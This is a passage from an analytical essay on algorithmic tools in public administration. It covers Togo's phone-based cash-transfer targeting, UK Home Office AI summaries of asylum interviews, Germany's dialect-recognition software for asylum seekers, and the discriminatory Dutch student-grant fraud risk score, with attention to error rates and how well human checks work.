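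Many people dropped out before the model's score mattered. About 40% of voters in the eligible areas tried to register, and 72% of attempted registrations succeeded, after four tries on average. The model identified 61% of the poorest people who registered. If these rates applied to all the poorest voters, about 18% of them would have been paid. A perfect model would have raised that to 29%, while doubling the number who tried to register would have raised it to 35%, if the budget had allowed it. The calculation is rough because the rates come from different groups, but it suggests that radio advertisements and help with registration mattered at least as much as the algorithm.

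### What a sample check can and cannot put right

The phone interviews took about 6,000 hours, a small fraction of the time needed to call every registrant. They also showed how many poor people each of the other methods would have missed, which case review could not do. An officer could correct a hundred files without learning whether the government should have paid everyone in particular prefectures instead.

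The same data can help decide whether to select people at all. The rural budget was about $4 million for 154,238 registrants, enough for $26 each or about $89 each for the poorest 29%. To compare such options, Aiken and colleagues gave each person a welfare score of

(y + b)^(1 − ρ) / (1 − ρ),

where y is the person's consumption, b is the payment, and ρ, which they set at 3, determines how much more a dollar matters to a poorer person. With ρ at 3, an extra dollar is worth eight times as much to someone living on $1 a day as to someone living on $2. Paying a well-chosen share of people then produced more total welfare than paying everyone, even with the model's errors. A lower ρ would make the case for selection weaker.

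But the sample check could not help the people who were wrongly rejected. Out of every 100 registrants, the programme could pay 29 and had to reject 71. If the model found 47% of the poorest 29, about 15 of the 71 rejections were mistakes. The survey could show the government that roughly one rejection in five was wrong, but not which ones. Other methods would have made more mistakes, but that does not help a mother who was wrongly left without money.

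An appeals process might have helped some of them. Since 22% of rejections were wrong, appeals officers would have reduced errors only if they overturned wrong rejections at more than 3.6 times the rate of correct ones (the first section gives the arithmetic). Officers who only listened to hardship stories might not have managed that, because most applicants were poor and could truthfully tell one. A short interview using the proxy means test might have worked better. The government would also have needed to reserve some money for successful appeals.

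A sample check, like case review, needs independent evidence. *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2023) analysed a randomised trial of the Novissi payments. According to J-PAL, a poverty research network, the comparison group of 21,410 people received the same total later, as a lump sum. In surveys, recipients reported better food security and mental health, but predictions from their phone records did not show similar gains. A government that checked the programme using only phone data could have concluded that the payments had not helped.

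### How quickly phone scores go out of date

Aiken and colleagues also tested what would have happened without a new survey in 2020. With a model or phone records about 18 months old, the share of payments going to the poorest fell by 10 to 14%, which erased nearly all of the model's advantage over geographic selection. Old records also could not have produced scores for 21% of the phone numbers in the 2020 survey, because those numbers had not been in use in 2019. When the government added the second 100 cantons in 2021, the researchers ran another phone survey and retrained the model.

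Retraining a model may not always restore its accuracy. Barriga-Cabanillas, Korb and Lybbert (2024), in *Time Is (Not) Money*, followed 505 phone users in Haiti between surveys in 2018 and 2021. The correlation between their model's predictions and household wealth fell from 0.44 to 0.37. A new model trained on the later survey did no better, at 0.32. The sample is too small to show that the new model was worse, but phone records may have become less informative, possibly because people had moved to apps such as WhatsApp, whose calls and messages do not appear in the records.

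### Bangladesh and Malawi

*Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) compares the phone model with other ways of finding the poorest 21% of households in southern Bangladesh, including drawing on people's knowledge of their neighbours. The study used detailed consumption surveys of about 5,000 households. A proxy means test found 52% of the poorest households, the phone model 32%, and meetings of 12 to 25 residents 26%. A lottery would have found 21%.

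The residents' poor result suggests that village leaders might not have been able to correct Togo's list. However, residents at the meetings were more likely to choose widows and widowers, perhaps because they knew about hardships that consumption figures miss or thought bereavement was itself a reason to help.

The proxy means test was the most accurate, but it requires a survey of every household. If that costs $20 a household, screening 100,000 households would use half of a $4 million budget but only 2% of a $100 million one. Aiken and colleagues estimate that phone scores would be the best choice for up to 30% of countries' social assistance programmes, mainly those with little money for each household they must screen.

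GiveDirectly used a version of the method in a 2025 pilot in Mzuzu, Malawi, which paid 12,800 low-income households. J-PAL's *Using machine learning and mobile phone data to improve the speed* reports that the pilot cut delivery time from nine months to three and a half and operating costs by 40%. These gains matter when families are short of food before the harvest, but J-PAL gives no exclusion error rate for the pilot. No pandemic prevented home visits, so GiveDirectly could estimate the rate by surveying a few hundred randomly chosen households that the model had rejected.

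## Interview summaries and dialect scores in asylum cases

Asylum caseworkers often have more material than they can comfortably read, including interview transcripts that may run to 50 pages, whereas officials in Togo knew almost nothing about an applicant beyond her registration details. Britain and Germany use software while officers are still deciding whether to grant protection. In Switzerland, GeoMatch was used only after that decision. In Britain, a language model summarises the interview, and caseworkers can check the summary against the transcript. German officers use software that estimates which dialect an applicant speaks, but they have very little to compare the result with if they doubt it.

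### The two British tools

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, gives its caseworkers two tools. Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) summarises the interview transcript. Asylum Policy Search (APS) is a chat interface for questions about an applicant's country, such as whether the police there protect women from violent husbands. It finds and summarises passages in the Home Office's country notes.

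Both tools run on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 report by the British digital rights campaign Open Rights Group. The tools write new text instead of pointing to existing passages, so either can misstate or omit a fact.

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a pilot of each tool.

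| | Interview summaries (ACS) | Policy search (APS) |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May–June, September–October | October–December |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

Caseworkers timed themselves, and the Home Office chose the participating offices by availability, so the savings are approximate.

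### Why the pilot did not test the caseworkers

Technical specialists read every ACS summary before any caseworker did. They removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, and caseworkers handled those cases without a summary. In a Home Office survey afterwards, six of the 26 users who answered (23%) said they were not fully confident in the remaining summaries.

The pilot therefore shows almost nothing about how well caseworkers catch errors. Measuring that requires showing them wrong summaries and counting how many they notice. These caseworkers could find only the mistakes that specialists had missed, and nobody counted those. The six doubters may have spotted real errors, or they may have distrusted the technology.

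The Home Office also had a sample of decisions rechecked. Decisions made with and without the tool were of similar quality, and reviewers traced none of the faults they found to a summary. This is reassuring about summaries that a specialist has approved, but it is little evidence of what would happen if caseworkers also received the 9% that specialists removed. The caseworkers interviewed did not feel that the summaries had influenced their decisions, but people often judge their own performance badly, as the bail experiment showed.

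The Home Office could run the missing test on closed cases, which would put no applicant at risk. If the 334 logged cases exclude those removed, specialists had removed about 33 bad summaries, which trainers could mix with good ones.

### Where the 23 minutes come from

The 23 minutes saved were 32% of the review time, which implies that caseworkers took about 72 minutes to review a transcript without the tool and 49 with it. For a 50-page transcript, that would be a drop from 86 seconds a page to 59, and the 59 seconds include time spent on the summary.

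Ministers say that caseworkers must still read all the evidence. But a caseworker who reads the summary and then the transcript at her old pace will need more than 72 minutes. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) concludes that the tool saves time only to the extent that caseworkers read the summary instead of the transcript.

This goes a little too far, because people read a long document faster when they already know the outline, and a caseworker returning to a claim after several weeks may need only a reminder. Some users described the summary as a refresher. The pilot recorded how long people took but not what they read, so its data can't show how much of the time saved came from faster reading and how much from skipped pages. The Home Office could find out by asking caseworkers about details that appear in the transcript but not in the summary.

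The time a check takes depends on the kind of mistake. If a summary gives the year of an arrest as 2019 and the transcript has 2021, a page reference would let a caseworker check the year in half a minute. At that rate, she could check a summary with 20 statements in ten minutes and still keep 13 of the 23 minutes she had saved. But the designers left references out of the pilot version to keep it simple, and some users said they saved hardly any time as a result.

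References would not help with omissions. If the applicant mentioned on page 31 that a policeman had come to her mother's house asking for her by name, and the summary leaves this out, no reference will lead the caseworker to page 31. The caseworker has to read the transcript to find it, and the summary may already have narrowed what she looks for.

The specialists who protected the pilot were also too expensive to keep. If a specialist needs as long as a caseworker to go through a transcript, checking one summary takes 72 minutes and saves a caseworker 23. Caseworkers could instead read everything at their old pace. At a 9% error rate, they would spend a little over four extra hours for each bad summary. That seems reasonable when a mistake might send someone back to the people she fled, but then there is little reason to have the summary.

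### What changed after the rollout

Caseworkers across the country have had APS since July 2025. Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), a record of written questions, includes an answer given to an MP on 20 April 2026 about the accuracy of both tools. In it, Alex Norris, then minister for border security and asylum, gave only the pilot figures for ACS's error rate and said the tool was not yet in general use.

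The summary tool, ACS, went live a week later, on 27 April. Another MP had asked how the department would stop inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. In his reply, also on Parallel Parliament, Norris pointed to the rule that caseworkers read all the evidence, and to regular quality checks on whether they considered every document. He did not mention any check on the summary before a caseworker sees it. For APS, experts were still testing the answers, and staff could report errors to a dedicated inbox. The department was still "setting out" similar arrangements for ACS on the day it launched.

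Specialists had read every summary in the pilot, but apparently they no longer did, so the caseworker was now the first person to see each one. The Home Office later had experts examine a sample. *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, from the immigration law news service EIN, reports that they checked 203 summaries between April and July and failed 22% of them. In a second review of 56 summaries, 30 failed.

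Counting only the 30 gives a failure rate of 15%. The Home Office has not said whether the experts chose the 203 at random. If they did, the true rate is probably between 11% and 20% on this stricter count and between 17% and 28% on the first. Both ranges are above the pilot's 9%, but the pilot defined failure differently. According to Illingworth, a summary now fails if experts judge it no use for getting to know the case, or if it scores two or below for factual consistency. Experts also score whether it leaves out the most important facts, but a low score for that cannot make it fail. Missing information was a reason to remove a summary in the pilot, so the new test is more lenient about omissions, which are the errors caseworkers are least able to notice.

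The experts also seem to have disagreed with one another. If the second review covered all 45 first-round failures, it reversed at least 15 of them. Even specialists whose only task is to check a summary evidently find it hard to decide whether it is good enough.

Open Rights Group objects that the Home Office checked only 0.3% of the summaries. That percentage is an estimate based on the average monthly caseload, from which the group assumed a total of about 70,000, because the department has not disclosed how many summaries it produced. The objection is weaker than it sounds, since a sample's precision depends much more on its size than on its share of the total. A random sample of 203 summaries is enough to establish that the failure rate is far too high to ignore, but too small to show whether summaries fail more often for Eritreans than for Iranians, or when the interpreter was poor.

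If the tool saved 23 minutes on each of 70,000 cases, it saved nearly 27,000 hours. Checking 2,000 summaries at 72 minutes each would take about 9% of that time and could begin to answer such questions.

As with Togo's phone survey, the sample does not help people outside it. At a 15% failure rate, 70,000 summaries would include roughly 10,000 bad ones. Illingworth found that the inbox for reporting them received seven reports in four months. Even if there were only a tenth as many summaries, caseworkers would have reported fewer than one bad summary in a hundred. Many may have noticed an error, ignored the summary and got on with the case, because reporting it takes time and does not help the claim they are handling. The reports are therefore poor evidence of what caseworkers notice and even weaker evidence that the tool works.

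The overall figures do not show faster decisions, which might have partly compensated for the tools' drawbacks. EIN reports the campaign's calculation that the average monthly number of initial decisions since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, while the average wait between interview and decision grew by 29%. Staffing, policy or the mix of claims could explain these changes, so they are not evidence that the tools slowed decisions.

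### A country note that nobody could find

Policy searches should be easier to check than interview summaries, because a caseworker can open the country note and look for the passage. The Home Office requires caseworkers to consult the full note, and pilot users said that 82% of their queries produced enough information and references. But the notes summarise other evidence, as Open Rights Group observes in *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), so checking a quotation against the note does not establish that the note is right or up to date.

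A case from July 2026 suggests that even the easy check does not always happen. The Home Office had refused protection to a Moroccan woman who said she had escaped a forced child marriage and feared that her husband would kill her. Its letter relied on a July 2021 country note (CPIN) as evidence that Morocco offered women like her sufficient protection. Neither the appeal judge nor the department's own country information team could find the note. The judge concluded that "it appears that no such CPIN has ever existed", according to the Law Platform's *UK judge questions Home Office's alleged AI use after fake evidence cited*, which relays a Guardian report. The department later produced an unpublished note that did not describe Morocco as generally safe for such women.

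The judge thought the letter looked AI-generated. The Home Office did not address that suggestion, and nobody has established that AI, let alone APS, was involved. Either way, an official sent the letter without checking the invented note, which would have taken a minute or two. The department nevertheless stopped testing APS, as the new minister, Anna Turley, confirmed in August.

### The legal opinion and the Home Office's reply

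In March 2026, Open Rights Group published a legal opinion it had commissioned from the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson. EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims* summarises their reasoning. An official deciding an asylum claim must consider all the relevant evidence, so a caseworker who relies on a summary that omits some of it may decide unlawfully. A wrong summary can also lead to a decision based on a material error of fact, and the barristers found no safeguard that requires caseworkers to check the summary against the transcript. They also say the Home Office had a duty to make proper inquiries into the tools' accuracy and bias before using them.

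They also argue that fairness entitles applicants to know that the Home Office is using AI and to see the summary of their interview. Turley wrote in August that claimants "are not specifically told" about the use of AI. Illingworth notes that applicants can correct the record of the interview but not the summary.

This last argument is the most persuasive in practical terms. The applicant knows what she said about the policeman at her mother's door, and she has more reason than anyone to notice that it is missing. With a translation, she or her lawyer could read the summary in a few minutes. Some applicants would try to add things they had not said, but the caseworker could settle any dispute by checking the relevant page of the transcript. The Home Office would get a check on omissions without paying anyone to reread all 50 pages. Applicants without a lawyer or a good translation would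 benefit less.

The Home Office has responded to critics by saying that people make the decisions. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who told WIRED that the tools help trained caseworkers in "navigating interview records and policy information". The spokesperson added that caseworkers cannot use the tools in isolation, and that the department monitors them and will publish new evaluations.

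If caseworkers do read every transcript carefully, that largely answers the worry about neglected evidence, but not the argument that applicants should see their summaries. Careful reading also reduces the time a summary can save. The barristers were writing for a campaign that wants the tools suspended, and their opinion is not a court ruling. But the Home Office is harder to believe because it confirmed that it had not followed the government's AI Playbook for these tools, as Deen (2026) reports in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, and because it has refused to release the prompts that specify what ACS should include. The independent inspector of borders and immigration has asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing next year's inspections.

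### How the German software scores a voice

Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF) has used its Dialect Identification Assistance System (DIAS) since 2017. It introduced the software after large numbers of asylum seekers arrived in 2015 and 2016 and a German far-right extremist obtained protection by posing as a Syrian. Staff use it for applicants over 14 who have no valid identity documents or whose documents look doubtful.

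Verfassungsblog's *Where Are You Really From?* (2026), an article on a legal blog, describes the process:

1. At registration, an official dials an internal number and asks the applicant to describe a picture over the phone in their mother tongue, for two or three minutes.
2. The software measures features of the recording, including how the applicant pronounces sounds, how often each sound occurs and how they build sentences.
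3. It compares these features with statistical models of the dialects it knows. These are five broad kinds of Arabic (Maghrebi, Egyptian, Levantine, Iraqi and Gulf), plus Dari and Farsi.
4. It produces a report that divides 100% among the dialects, for example 85% Gulf, 10% Levantine and 5% Maghrebi.

BAMF has not published the exact calculation, but classifiers of this kind typically calculate how well each model fits the recording, then scale the results to add up to 100%. If the Gulf model fits 17 times as well as the Maghrebi model, and the Levantine model fits twice as well as the Maghrebi model, the Gulf, Levantine and Maghrebi shares are 17, 2 and 1 out of 20, which gives the percentages above.

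The percentages compare the recording only with the dialects in the system, so the 85% is not the chance that the applicant comes from the Gulf. Someone who speaks a dialect outside the system could still get a high score for whichever model fits least badly, unless the software can reject all of them. BAMF says it uses DIAS only for people who speak one of the listed dialects, but staff turn to the software because they are unsure where someone comes from.

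The officer cannot check the score against the recording the way a British caseworker can check a summary against the transcript. She probably doesn't speak Levantine Arabic, and even if she did, she could not tell why the software classified the speech as Gulf Arabic. An interpreter might have an opinion about the accent, but a good interpreter is not necessarily an expert on dialects.

### Recognition rates and the linguists' objections

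According to Manzotti's *A European language detection software to determine asylum seekers' country of origin*, the government reported that DIAS recognised Arabic dialects correctly 80% of the time in 2017 and 87% in 2023. The rate for the other languages was 75% in 2022. BAMF now gives a figure of up to 85%.

These are the agency's own figures, and it is hard to know what they mean for applicants. Calculating such a rate requires already knowing each speaker's dialect, and nobody knows it for applicants whose origin is in doubt. A technical university in Nuremberg evaluated the system in 2024, but the results were still unpublished in June 2026. Verfassungsblog reports that BAMF last checked its training data properly in 2023.

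Some linguists doubt that the task is possible. Mark Liberman directs the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania, which supplies most of BAMF's training data. AlgorithmWatch's *The BAMF's controversial dialect recognition software* quotes him as saying that there is no well-defined line between a language and a dialect, and that drawing sharp boundaries between spoken Persian, Dari and Pashto is "probably pretty much hopeless", though he stresses that he is not an expert on Persian languages. BAMF stopped using the software for Pashto in April 2023.

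Dialect boundaries also don't always match national borders. Many people in eastern Syria speak a dialect closer to Iraqi Arabic than to the Arabic of Damascus. Someone who has spent six years in Turkey and Egypt on the way to Germany may also have picked up new habits of speech. In both cases, the software's result could contradict a truthful account.

Manzotti has a more basic objection, which better training data would not resolve. People's speech reflects where they have lived and whom they have talked to, while an asylum claim depends on nationality. An Afghan citizen who grew up in a refugee family in Tehran may speak like an Iranian, so DIAS could indicate the wrong country even if it identified his dialect perfectly.

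### Fourteen truthful applicants for every four false claims

Even without those problems, a tool that is 85% accurate would contradict many truthful people, because most of those who take the test may be telling the truth. Suppose 100 applicants take it and 95 have stated their origin truthfully. Suppose also that the software is right 85% of the time for both truthful and untruthful applicants, that every error about a truthful applicant contradicts their claim, and that the software exposes a false claim only when it is right.

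The software would then contradict about 14 of the 95 truthful applicants (15%) and about four of the five others (85%). More than three quarters of the people it contradicts would be telling the truth.

The 95% is an assumption, because nobody knows how many applicants without papers misstate their origin. If t is the share who are truthful and a is the software's accuracy, the share of contradicted applicants who are telling the truth is

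t(1 − a) / [t(1 − a) + (1 − t)a].

| Truthful applicants out of 100 | Accuracy | Truthful applicants contradicted | False claims found | Share of contradicted applicants who are truthful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 75% | 23.8 | 3.8 | 86% |
| 95 | 85% | 14.3 | 4.3 | 77% |
| 95 | 95% | 4.8 | 4.8 | 50% |
| 80 | 85% | 12.0 | 17.0 | 41% |

When the accuracy equals the share of applicants who are truthful, half of the reported contradictions are wrong. An officer who suspects that one applicant in five is lying would therefore find the same report much more convincing than would a colleague who suspects one in twenty. Neither has good data for the estimate.

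The other assumptions are crude too. If the software misidentifies a truthful applicant's dialect, the dialect it picks may still be spoken in the country the applicant named, so the error would not count against some truthful people. A liar might also name a country where people speak as he does, and the software's result would then support his claim.

The score is still informative. In the main example, the chance that a claim is false rises from 5% to 23% when the software contradicts it and falls below 1% when the software agrees. A contradiction is therefore a good reason to ask a few more questions about an applicant's home town, but a very poor reason to disbelieve the applicant. If officers sided with the software in a third of contradictions, without being able to tell when it was right, they would disbelieve about five truthful applicants for every one or two false claims they found.

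### How much the score counts

The German government says a dialect result can neither confirm nor refute a person's origin. Officers use it to prepare questions for the interview, and if it contradicts the applicant's story, they must tell the applicant and let them respond. In very exceptional cases, BAMF can ask outside linguists to analyse a new and longer recording.

Officers would be right to treat the dialect score as weak evidence, but nobody outside BAMF can tell whether they do. When a researcher asked how officers weigh the report in their final decisions, BAMF could not say precisely, according to Verfassungsblog. BAMF does not properly train staff in how the software works and where it fails, or in automation bias. For many applicants without papers, according to the same article, dialect is the only evidence of origin apart from what they say. AlgorithmWatch reports, without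 giving details, that the software has strongly influenced some cases.

Officers see the score before the interview, which makes undue influence more likely. Manzotti finds it hard to believe that this does not prejudice them. An officer who has read "85% Gulf" may hear an ordinary hesitation about a street name in Aleppo as a sign of lying. BAMF could still record the voice sample at registration but keep the result sealed until the officer had interviewed the applicant and written down a view. This would prevent the officer from using the score to plan questions, and she would sometimes have to call the applicant back. The extra appointments are probably worth it, because the tool may be wrong about three contradictions in four.

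BAMF could also send linguists a random sample of recordings, including some where the software's result matched the applicant's stated origin. Human dialect analysis is also controversial, so the linguists' answers would not settle where anyone came from. But if their answers often differed from the software's, that would show that officers should give the score less weight.

Other governments may soon have to decide how to use a tool like this. The EU's asylum agency plans to develop a shared language detection system over about ten years, and Manzotti expects it to draw heavily on DIAS. The EU's AI Act permits the use of AI to identify people without papers in some circumstances. Manzotti also expects border staff to use the system in the screening that new EU rules require before an asylum claim is examined. Officials have at most seven days to complete that screening, and the nationality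 they record can lead to a faster procedure with fewer safeguards. Applicants may have a note added that the record is wrong, but this does not change the outcome of the screening. In Germany, by contrast, applicants can dispute the score in an interview.

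## Fraud checks on Dutch student grants

The Dutch education agency, DUO, used a risk score from 2012 to 2023 that was simple enough for students to have calculated their own by hand if DUO had published the rules. German asylum officers, however, cannot follow how the dialect software scores a voice. Despite its simplicity, DUO's score selected students with a non-European background disproportionately often, and the staff who reviewed the results widened the gap.

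DUO pays student grants. Students living away from their parents could receive up to about €2,000 a year more than those living at home. After press reports in 2009 that some students were claiming the higher grant while living at home, DUO and the education ministry designed a system of checks. PwC's *Onderzoek misbruik uitwonendenbeurs* (2024), an investigation commissioned by the ministry, counts about 24,000 home visits between 2012 and 2022.

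### From a score to a fine

The checks had five steps:

1. Software gave a risk score to every student with the higher grant in an area where inspectors were available.
2. Starting with the highest scores, a DUO employee looked up details such as housemates, floor space and the location of the school, and decided whether to order a home visit.
3. An outside inspector visited the address unannounced, or took statements from witnesses if a visit was impossible, and sent DUO a report with a recommendation.
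4. A DUO employee decided whether the student lived there. If not, DUO reclaimed the extra money and, until late 2022, added a standard fine of 50%.
5. The student could object to DUO and then appeal to a court.

Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, give the formula for the score:

score = E × (D + A).

E depended on the type of education and was 1.2 or 1.1 for vocational courses, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. D depended on age and distance from the parents' address, and ranged from 5 points for students over 25 who lived more than 50 km away to 120 for those aged 15 to 18 in the same postcode. A added as many as 30 points for certain mismatches between DUO's records and the municipal register. DUO treated 60 points as high risk and 80 as very high.

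A 19-year-old who lives 3 km from her parents gets 75 points for D. If she has no mismatches, she scores 90 in the lowest level of vocational education, which is very high risk, and 60 at university, which is just high enough to count as high risk. If the vocational student moves 30 km away, her score drops to 30, which is low.

In 2017 the first step excluded 98% of students. Staff ordered visits for 36% of those who remained, and DUO concluded that about 40% of the students visited did not live at their registered address.

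### Simple rules, kept secret and never tested

Only a few employees at DUO and the ministry knew the details of the score. DUO never wrote a description of it, which students would have needed to object to being profiled. Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* adds that this secrecy made it hard for students and their lawyers to challenge decisions. Lawyers disputed the grounds for selection in two early court cases, but the judges rejected the argument.

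The manual step was the most opaque part of the process, harder to follow than the score. Staff had a list of reasons for and against a visit but no guidance on how to weigh them, and they could look up whatever else they thought useful. PwC found that nobody could reproduce the staff's selections.

Publishing the score would have ended the secrecy, but reading the rules was not enough to reveal the problem. In 2017, as a scandal over childcare benefits was emerging, ministry officials examined the criteria DUO used to select students. They found age, education and distance, but no nationality or surname, and concluded that there could be no discrimination. To see the problem, they would have had to look at who was selected, as the project's steering group had done in February 2010. The group knew then that the criteria mainly picked out vocational students with surnames that did not sound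 Dutch, but it did not investigate further.

DUO and the ministry also never properly tested whether the score found misuse. Officials and investigators had drawn up the profile in a workshop and refined it after a pilot at about 80 addresses. After that, DUO's annual reports to the ministry mainly covered costs, revenue and the share of visits that led to a correction, and the ministry assumed all was well because it heard of no problems.

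DUO had data it could have used to test the score. In 2014 and 2017 it checked random samples, 615 students in all, to estimate how common misuse was. PwC later applied the score to these students. It flagged 26% of those found misusing the grant and 24% of the others, which is hardly better than random selection.

The evidence for this is thin. PwC's percentages imply that 19 of the 615 students were found misusing the grant and that the score had flagged five of them. With so few cases, the score's true detection rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 51%. The test also groups together everyone above 60 points, whereas staff started with the highest-scoring students, for whom the score may have been more useful. DUO sent no inspector to sampled students whom staff had cleared in a desk review, so any misuse among them went unrecorded.

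Random checks found much less misuse than DUO's regular checks, and DUO's staff took this as a sign that the targeting worked.

### How large the disparities were

PwC had no data on individual students' backgrounds, so it compared neighbourhoods. About a quarter of the students lived in areas where at least 40% of residents had a migration background. PwC divided the chance of selection in other areas by the chance in these areas. It treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of bias, a threshold American agencies have used since 1978.

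| | Areas with at least 40% | Other areas | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students flagged by the score | 36 of 141 (26%) | 110 of 474 (23%) | 0.91 |
| Flagged students whom staff chose for a visit | 31 of 36 (86%) | 71 of 110 (65%) | 0.75 |
| Both steps together | 31 of 141 (22%) | 71 of 474 (15%) | 0.68 |

In these samples, most of the disparity came from the staff. The regular checks show a similar pattern. In the seven years for which PwC had data, the manual step fell below 0.8 every year, and the score fell below 0.8 in three.

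Neighbourhoods are a crude measure of migration background, because many residents of these areas have none and many people who have one live elsewhere. This probably hides part of the difference between individuals. DUO therefore asked Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, to link DUO's records to students' countries of birth and origin. The office released only group totals, covering more than 300,000 students between 2014 and 2022. *DUO CUB*, an analysis of these data by the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit, concludes that the score was biased against students with a non-European background and that manual selection reinforced the bias.

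Holstege and colleagues, most of them from the same non-profit, examined 298,882 students from 2014 and 2019. Their software grouped students by education, age and distance from their parents, without using their origin. They then used the official totals to estimate how many students in each group had a non-European background. The table shows the 2014 results, leaving out students whose distance was unknown.

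| Group | Students | High risk | Non-European background (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students, typically far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Mainly higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| More vocational students, closer to their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

If background made no difference to the score within each group, these figures would imply that DUO rated about 28% of students with a non-European background as high risk, compared with 18% of the others. The ratio of the lower rate to the higher is about 0.65, well below the ratio PwC's samples showed for the score. The estimate is rough because nobody outside the statistics office could see any individual's background.

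The disparity was larger still by the end of the process. In May 2024, the education minister told parliament that 86% of students who objected to a decision had a non-European background (Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap, *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap*, 2024). Among all students scored, the share was about 19% in 2014 and 30% in 2019, judging by Holstege and colleagues' estimates. The minister added that the bias looked stronger than PwC had found and seemed to extend to the home visits. Part of the 86% may reflect which students chose to object, since Algorithm Audit found no bias in the appeal procedure.

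### Why staff added to the bias

Staff can correct an algorithm's selections only if they make different mistakes from the algorithm. DUO's staff looked for odd combinations of the student's address, the parents' address and the location of the school. Living near one's parents already added points to the student's score, so staff were often counting the same fact twice, much as participants in the bail experiment gave extra weight to prior convictions that were already included in the score. Among people who have left home, those with Turkish-Dutch or Moroccan-Dutch parents live much closer to their parents, on average, than those without a migration background. Both the score and the staff's selection therefore made them more likely to be chosen for a visit.

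The reasons for ruling out a visit also favoured students without a migration background, who are overrepresented in Dutch student houses. Staff skipped anyone living in such a house, which seems sensible, since few people would rent a room there and go on living with their parents. But residents often choose new housemates at an informal interview, and research cited by PwC suggests that this can lead to discrimination. A student who was turned away and rented a room from an aunt instead did not get this exemption.

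These rules of thumb could produce a disparity even if nobody intended to discriminate, and Algorithm Audit stresses that its findings do not imply deliberate selection. The findings do not rule out prejudice either. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports that inspectors visited students of non-European descent more often than others even when their risk was low, which the score alone cannot explain.

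Staff learned only about the students they sent inspectors to visit, so experience did not correct their habits. Suppose two groups of 1,000 students each contain 50 who misuse the grant. If DUO visits 200 students from the first group and 40 from the second, it will find about ten cases in the first and two in the second. A caseworker who remembers the files will think five in six offenders come from the first group, and will look there again.

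Dividing the cases by the visits would give 5% for both groups and reveal the mistake. DUO did not record students' origin, but it could have made the comparison by neighbourhood, as PwC later did. In most years, visits in areas with many migrants led to a correction slightly less often than visits elsewhere, which suggests that staff had ordered them on weaker grounds. In 2014 and 2017, they led to a correction more often. This comparison could not reveal misuse in student houses, because staff ordered no visits there.

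The random samples also found more misuse in these areas. PwC's percentages imply 10 cases among 141 students there, against 9 among 474 elsewhere. The difference may be real, although the numbers are tiny and staff choices partly determined whom inspectors visited. It still doesn't vindicate the system, because the score missed nine of the ten cases in these areas, compared with about half of the cases elsewhere. Among flagged students who were not found misusing the grant, staff also chose 86% in these areas for a visit, against 63% elsewhere.

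### Was the home visit independent evidence?

A home visit could supply information that the score lacked, such as whether the student had a bed, clothes and textbooks at the address. The inspector could photograph these items with permission. PwC considered DUO's written guidelines for inspectors clear and complete.

The inspectors' reports were less reliable than the guidelines. In 2013, DUO's own fraud team noted in its minutes "a certain bias" in the reports, which then affected the rest of the process. The following year the team discussed a case in which an inspector had presented an illiterate grandmother as an accomplice. Inspectors also knew that DUO had selected the student for a check, so an ambiguous room could easily look suspicious. A student who keeps half her clothes at her parents' house and goes home every weekend might have little to show an inspector.

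The random samples add to the doubt. In them, about 5% of the students whom both the score and the staff picked out turned out to be misusing the grant, compared with about 40% of those visited in the regular checks of 2017. Much of this gap may be because the regular checks concentrated on the very highest scores. But inspectors and staff may also have been quicker to find misuse when they expected it. DUO could have tested this by sending inspectors out without telling them why an address had been chosen, but it never did.

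The next step also provided little protection. The same small team selected students, read the inspectors' reports and decided on the sanctions. Its instructions did not explain how to weigh the evidence, and colleagues gave a second opinion only when someone asked for one, usually in difficult cases. The law had also become easier to enforce in 2012, because DUO no longer had to prove that a student lived with their parents, only that the student did not live at the registered address.

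Better home visits would have prevented wrongful fines, but the selection would still have been unfair. Even if the inspector makes no mistakes and clears an honest student, a stranger has still looked through her bedroom because she studies at a vocational college near her parents.

### The rulings and the repayment

The Dutch data protection authority concluded in November 2024 that the score was discriminatory and therefore unlawful. The authority's lawyers found no objective justification for the criteria, according to Computable, a Dutch technology magazine. DataGuidance, a legal information service, reports that DUO had breached the requirement to process personal data lawfully in Article 5(1)(a) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Amnesty International welcomed the conclusion but criticised the authority for not fully testing each criterion against discrimination law.

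A court had already gone further on 29 October 2024, when the district court of Overijssel, named in a DUO letter on its next steps, annulled a decision to take away a student's higher grant. According to Amnesty International's summary, the court did so because DUO had used a discriminatory risk profile in deciding to investigate the student. A sanction could therefore be annulled because of how DUO had selected the student, regardless of what the inspector had found at the address.

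In November the government announced that it would reverse every decision based on the system and repay the students, at a cost of €61 million. Some people who did misuse the grant will therefore get their money back. DUO could have tried to re-examine each file instead, but PwC had found that the reasons for individual visits could no longer be established objectively, and the review would have relied on the same inspectors' reports. Repaying everyone seems the better choice, although it does nothing for honest students who were visited but not fined. The Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap later told parliament that former students were also claiming damages and that many reported mental health problems after their sanctions.

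### Choosing students at random

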